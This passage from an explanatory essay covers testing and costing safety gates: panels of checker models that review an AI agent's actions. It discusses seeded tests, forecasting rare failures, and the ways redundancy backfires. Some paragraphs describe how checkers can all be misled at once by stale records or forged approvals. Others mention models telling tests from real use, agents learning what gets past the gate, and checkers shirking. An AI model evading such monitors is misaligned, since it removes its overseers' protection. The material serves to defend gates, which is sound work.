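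Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) and reviewed it in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Testing, redundancy and good engineering practice each support only limited claims, and even together they often fall several orders of magnitude short of what an application requires. Cheaper computers have since made very long simulated tests possible, but those tests are only as reliable as the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are right. Littlewood and Strigini say the limit depends on the system and the evidence, and that they did not set the fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands that other writers have attributed to the 1993 article.

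Running 3,000 tests on a gate is feasible. A target of 0.001 catastrophes a year would require 300,000 tests. If people mislabelled one test request in 10,000, about 30 labels would be wrong, which could determine the result.

### Running a seeded test

The test needs a copy of the gate that has the same checkers, instructions, records and tools but only logs the action at the final step. Seeded requests should be mixed with ordinary ones, because a checker that recognises a test may behave differently. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangers can go undetected. The operator can have another model try to pick out the seeded requests, and rewrite them if it succeeds more often than chance.

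Testers should build some requests to mislead every checker at once. In the disk example, they could change the copied inventory so that it lists a disk in use as unused. They could also forge an approval in a file that all the checkers read, or write an instruction that uses "backup" in two senses. The operator should count these cases separately. Testers choose them for their difficulty, so the pass rate on them does not directly measure the pass rate in real use.

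These test cases can still improve the estimate if the operator knows how common each kind of case is. Suppose that stale records lie behind 2% of real dangerous requests, and that the gate passes 100 of 200 such test cases. Stale records then contribute 2% × 50%, or 1%, to the overall pass rate, with a 95% interval from 0.86% to 1.14%. A random sample of 3,000 dangerous requests, of which the gate passes 30, gives a wider interval, from 0.7% to 1.4%. The weak point is now the 2% figure, because an error in it changes the result proportionally.

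The next step is to remove one checker at a time. If the checkers vote separately, the recorded votes are enough for this. In the running case, about 30 of 3,000 seeded requests pass all three checkers, and about 35 would pass if any one checker were removed. Each checker therefore prevents about 0.16 catastrophes a year that the other two would allow, and adds 19,200 refusals of harmless requests. The estimate of 0.16 rests on only five requests, so the true number could be less than half or more than twice that.

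Removing checkers one at a time can also make two useful ones look worthless. If two checkers both look up when a program last wrote to a disk, removing only one changes nothing, but if both are removed, the remaining checkers reach the wrong conclusion from the stale inventory. The operator should therefore also test removing groups of checkers that use the same evidence or method.

Designs should be compared at equal refusal rates and equal computation, because any gate can look safer by refusing more. Suppose the operator replaces the third model with a program that reads the storage logs and takes about as much computation. If the program stops 80% of the shared failures and nothing else, false approvals fall from 1.007 to 0.36 a year. Comparing this design with one that uses nine models would have hidden how little the extra models contribute, because both would have looked better than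 a single checker.

The operator has to repeat the test after any change of model, prompt, tool or source of evidence, because the old result applies to a different gate. But repeating the test until the gate passes is cheating. A gate that lets through exactly 0.1% of dangerous requests has a 5% chance of stopping all 3,000 in one test, but a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten tests. If the operator repairs the gate after a miss, they have to test it on new requests, because engineers may have fixed only the cases they saw.

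### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Even a test with no misses can show which requests came closest to passing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of information to forecast how a model will behave over many more queries than anyone has tested.

Their method starts with the probability p that a particular query produces the bad behaviour. A query that never succeeds in one attempt may succeed in one of 500. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Statistical theory suggests that in many cases the highest scores follow a straight line:

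ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = a × ψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score at that point is the forecast for the most dangerous of n queries.

Most of their experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested up to 1,000 queries and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of sampling whole answers.

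The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. In a smaller experiment that did sample whole answers, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

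An operator could apply the method to a gate by running each checker many times on every seeded request. If three checkers approve a request in 10%, 20% and 5% of runs, multiplying those rates gives a 0.1% chance that all three approve it. The rates can be multiplied because the request and the evidence stay the same, which leaves only the random variation in each model's answers. Anything that misleads all three checkers is already included in the calculation, because it raises each checker's own approval rate.

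Such a forecast could fail in the running case, where a stale inventory makes every checker approve 1% of dangerous requests every time. Suppose each checker approves any other dangerous request 4% of the time. A sample of 100 seeded requests then has a 37% chance of containing none that always pass. Every request in that sample would look equally safe, and a line fitted to their scores could not predict the requests that always pass. The method extrapolates from a smooth tail, but these failures form a separate group. Jones and colleagues also did not test what happens when the queries in use differ from those in the test, as they would if agents learned what gets past the gate.

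### What a gate costs in a year

Running a gate takes computation and time, and its refusals take people's attention. The table assumes that each call to a checker costs one cent, that the gate calls its checkers one at a time and stops at the first refusal, and that one in ten false refusals takes three minutes of a person's time. These figures are illustrative.

| In a year | One checker | Three, all must approve | Nine, all must approve |
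|---|---|---|---|
| Checker calls | 1.0 million | 2.9 million | 8.3 million |
| Cost of calls | €10,000 | €29,400 | €83,100 |
| False refusals | 20,000 | 58,800 | 166,000 |
| Staff time on refusals | 100 hours | 294 hours | 830 hours |
| False approvals | 5 | 1.007 | 1.000 |

Moving from one checker to three costs €19,400 a year in calls and prevents four catastrophes a year. Moving from three to nine costs another €53,700 a year and prevents one catastrophe about every 150 years, or roughly €8 million per catastrophe prevented, not counting the cost of refusals.

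Delays add up over a long job. If each call takes two seconds, an agent that makes 500 requests waits 49 minutes when three checkers review each request in turn. Asking all three at once cuts the wait to about 17 minutes, but uses three calls even when the first checker would have refused the request. For some work, such as restarting a failed service, the delay can do harm.

Human attention is harder to obtain than computation. Reid and colleagues list oversight saturating faster than people can intervene as a separate failure. Extra refusals also use up attention that reviewers need for the few requests that matter.

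If a person needs ten minutes to write and label each seeded request, preparing 3,000 takes 500 hours. Running them through three checkers costs about €90, so the test is cheap to repeat after a model change as long as the people who adjust the gate haven't seen the requests.

### When extra checkers add risk

Adding checkers also makes outages more frequent. If each checker is available 99.9% of the time and outages are independent, at least one of three is unavailable for 26 hours a year, and at least one of nine for 79 hours. If the gate refuses every request during those hours, the fleet stops. If the operator instead lets requests through whenever a checker is unavailable, the larger panel is more dangerous, allowing 1.9 catastrophes a year compared with 1.3 for the panel of three.

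The political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader case against redundancy in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which asks whether more guards make nuclear sites safer. Extra guards can raise the chance that at least one is working for the attackers. Guards may also do less when they expect others to do the job, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers who feel better protected may take greater risks, which can cancel the added protection.

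A compromised checker is less dangerous than a compromised guard at a nuclear site, provided that the checker's only power is to refuse requests. The guard has weapons and keys, but under a unanimous rule the checker cannot open the gate alone. It can still leak the requests it reads, and each additional model supplier that receives them increases that risk.

In the running case, each checker misses about 4% of the dangerous requests that carry no shared failure. Shirking would have to raise that rate above 34% to make three checkers worse than one, but a rise to 12% would make three worse than two. These figures assume that the lapses stay independent. If every checker skipped the same tedious step because it expected the others to do it, the lapse would become a shared failure.

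Greater risk-taking is the more serious threat to a gate, because people may give agents wider permissions once they trust the checks. Going from one checker to three reduces false approvals fivefold, so the benefit disappears if agents then make five times as many dangerous requests. Going from three to nine helps so little that 0.7% more dangerous requests would cancel the benefit. A seeded test cannot detect such an increase because it measures only the share of dangerous requests that pass, so the operator also has to track how many the agents make.

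Sagan's argument shows that redundancy can backfire, but not how often it does. Accidents are investigated, while a backup that worked leaves little trace, so a collection of accidents makes redundancy look worse than it is. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting made failures more than ten times rarer despite the shared errors. An operator with a safer gate may also reasonably take more risk to let agents do more useful work, if it knows how much of the added safety it is giving up.

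Wages and boredom can't explain shirking by language models, though the models may imitate people who shirk. There seem to be no direct tests of shirking in AI checkers. The closest evidence comes from *Can AI Agents Agree?*, in which a warning that some agents might be malicious made honest agents less likely to reach agreement. What a model is told about its group can therefore change its behaviour, but the experiment did not measure how carefully the agents worked.

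An operator could run the missing test with its seeded requests by telling a checker either that it is the only one, that two others will also review the request, or that two others have already approved it. If the checker refuses fewer dangerous requests in the last two conditions, it should vote without being told about the others. To test whether teams take more risks when they have an extra checker, the operator could add one for a random half of its teams, then compare the two halves on the permissions they grant and the dangerous requests their agents make over the following months.

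### Evidence from fleets in use

Published evidence from working fleets rarely measures catastrophes. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code are unusually direct evidence because they come from a gate in everyday use and include 52 real dangerous actions. They show that the gate misses a substantial share of such actions, but not how many of the misses would have ended in a catastrophe. METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face explains one severe failure in detail, but a single incident gives no failure rate.

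According to Reid and colleagues, researchers often disagree even on how to estimate a single agent's failure rate. Bengio and colleagues describe evidence on AI risks as slow to emerge and hard to assess. Formal verification had a similar gap in 2011, when Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

Operators could learn more by counting near misses, such as deletions that the gate approved but somebody reversed during a waiting period. Near misses are more common than catastrophes and show which kinds of harmful request the gate approves. Like any other count, this one needs careful interpretation, because it would leave out leaks, which have no waiting period.

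Pooling records across fleets would help too, but less than the number of fleets suggests. If thirty similar fleets each go a year without a catastrophe and their failures are independent, the rule of three puts the average rate below 0.1 catastrophes per fleet per year. If all thirty use the same model, though, one undiscovered flaw could affect every fleet the following year.
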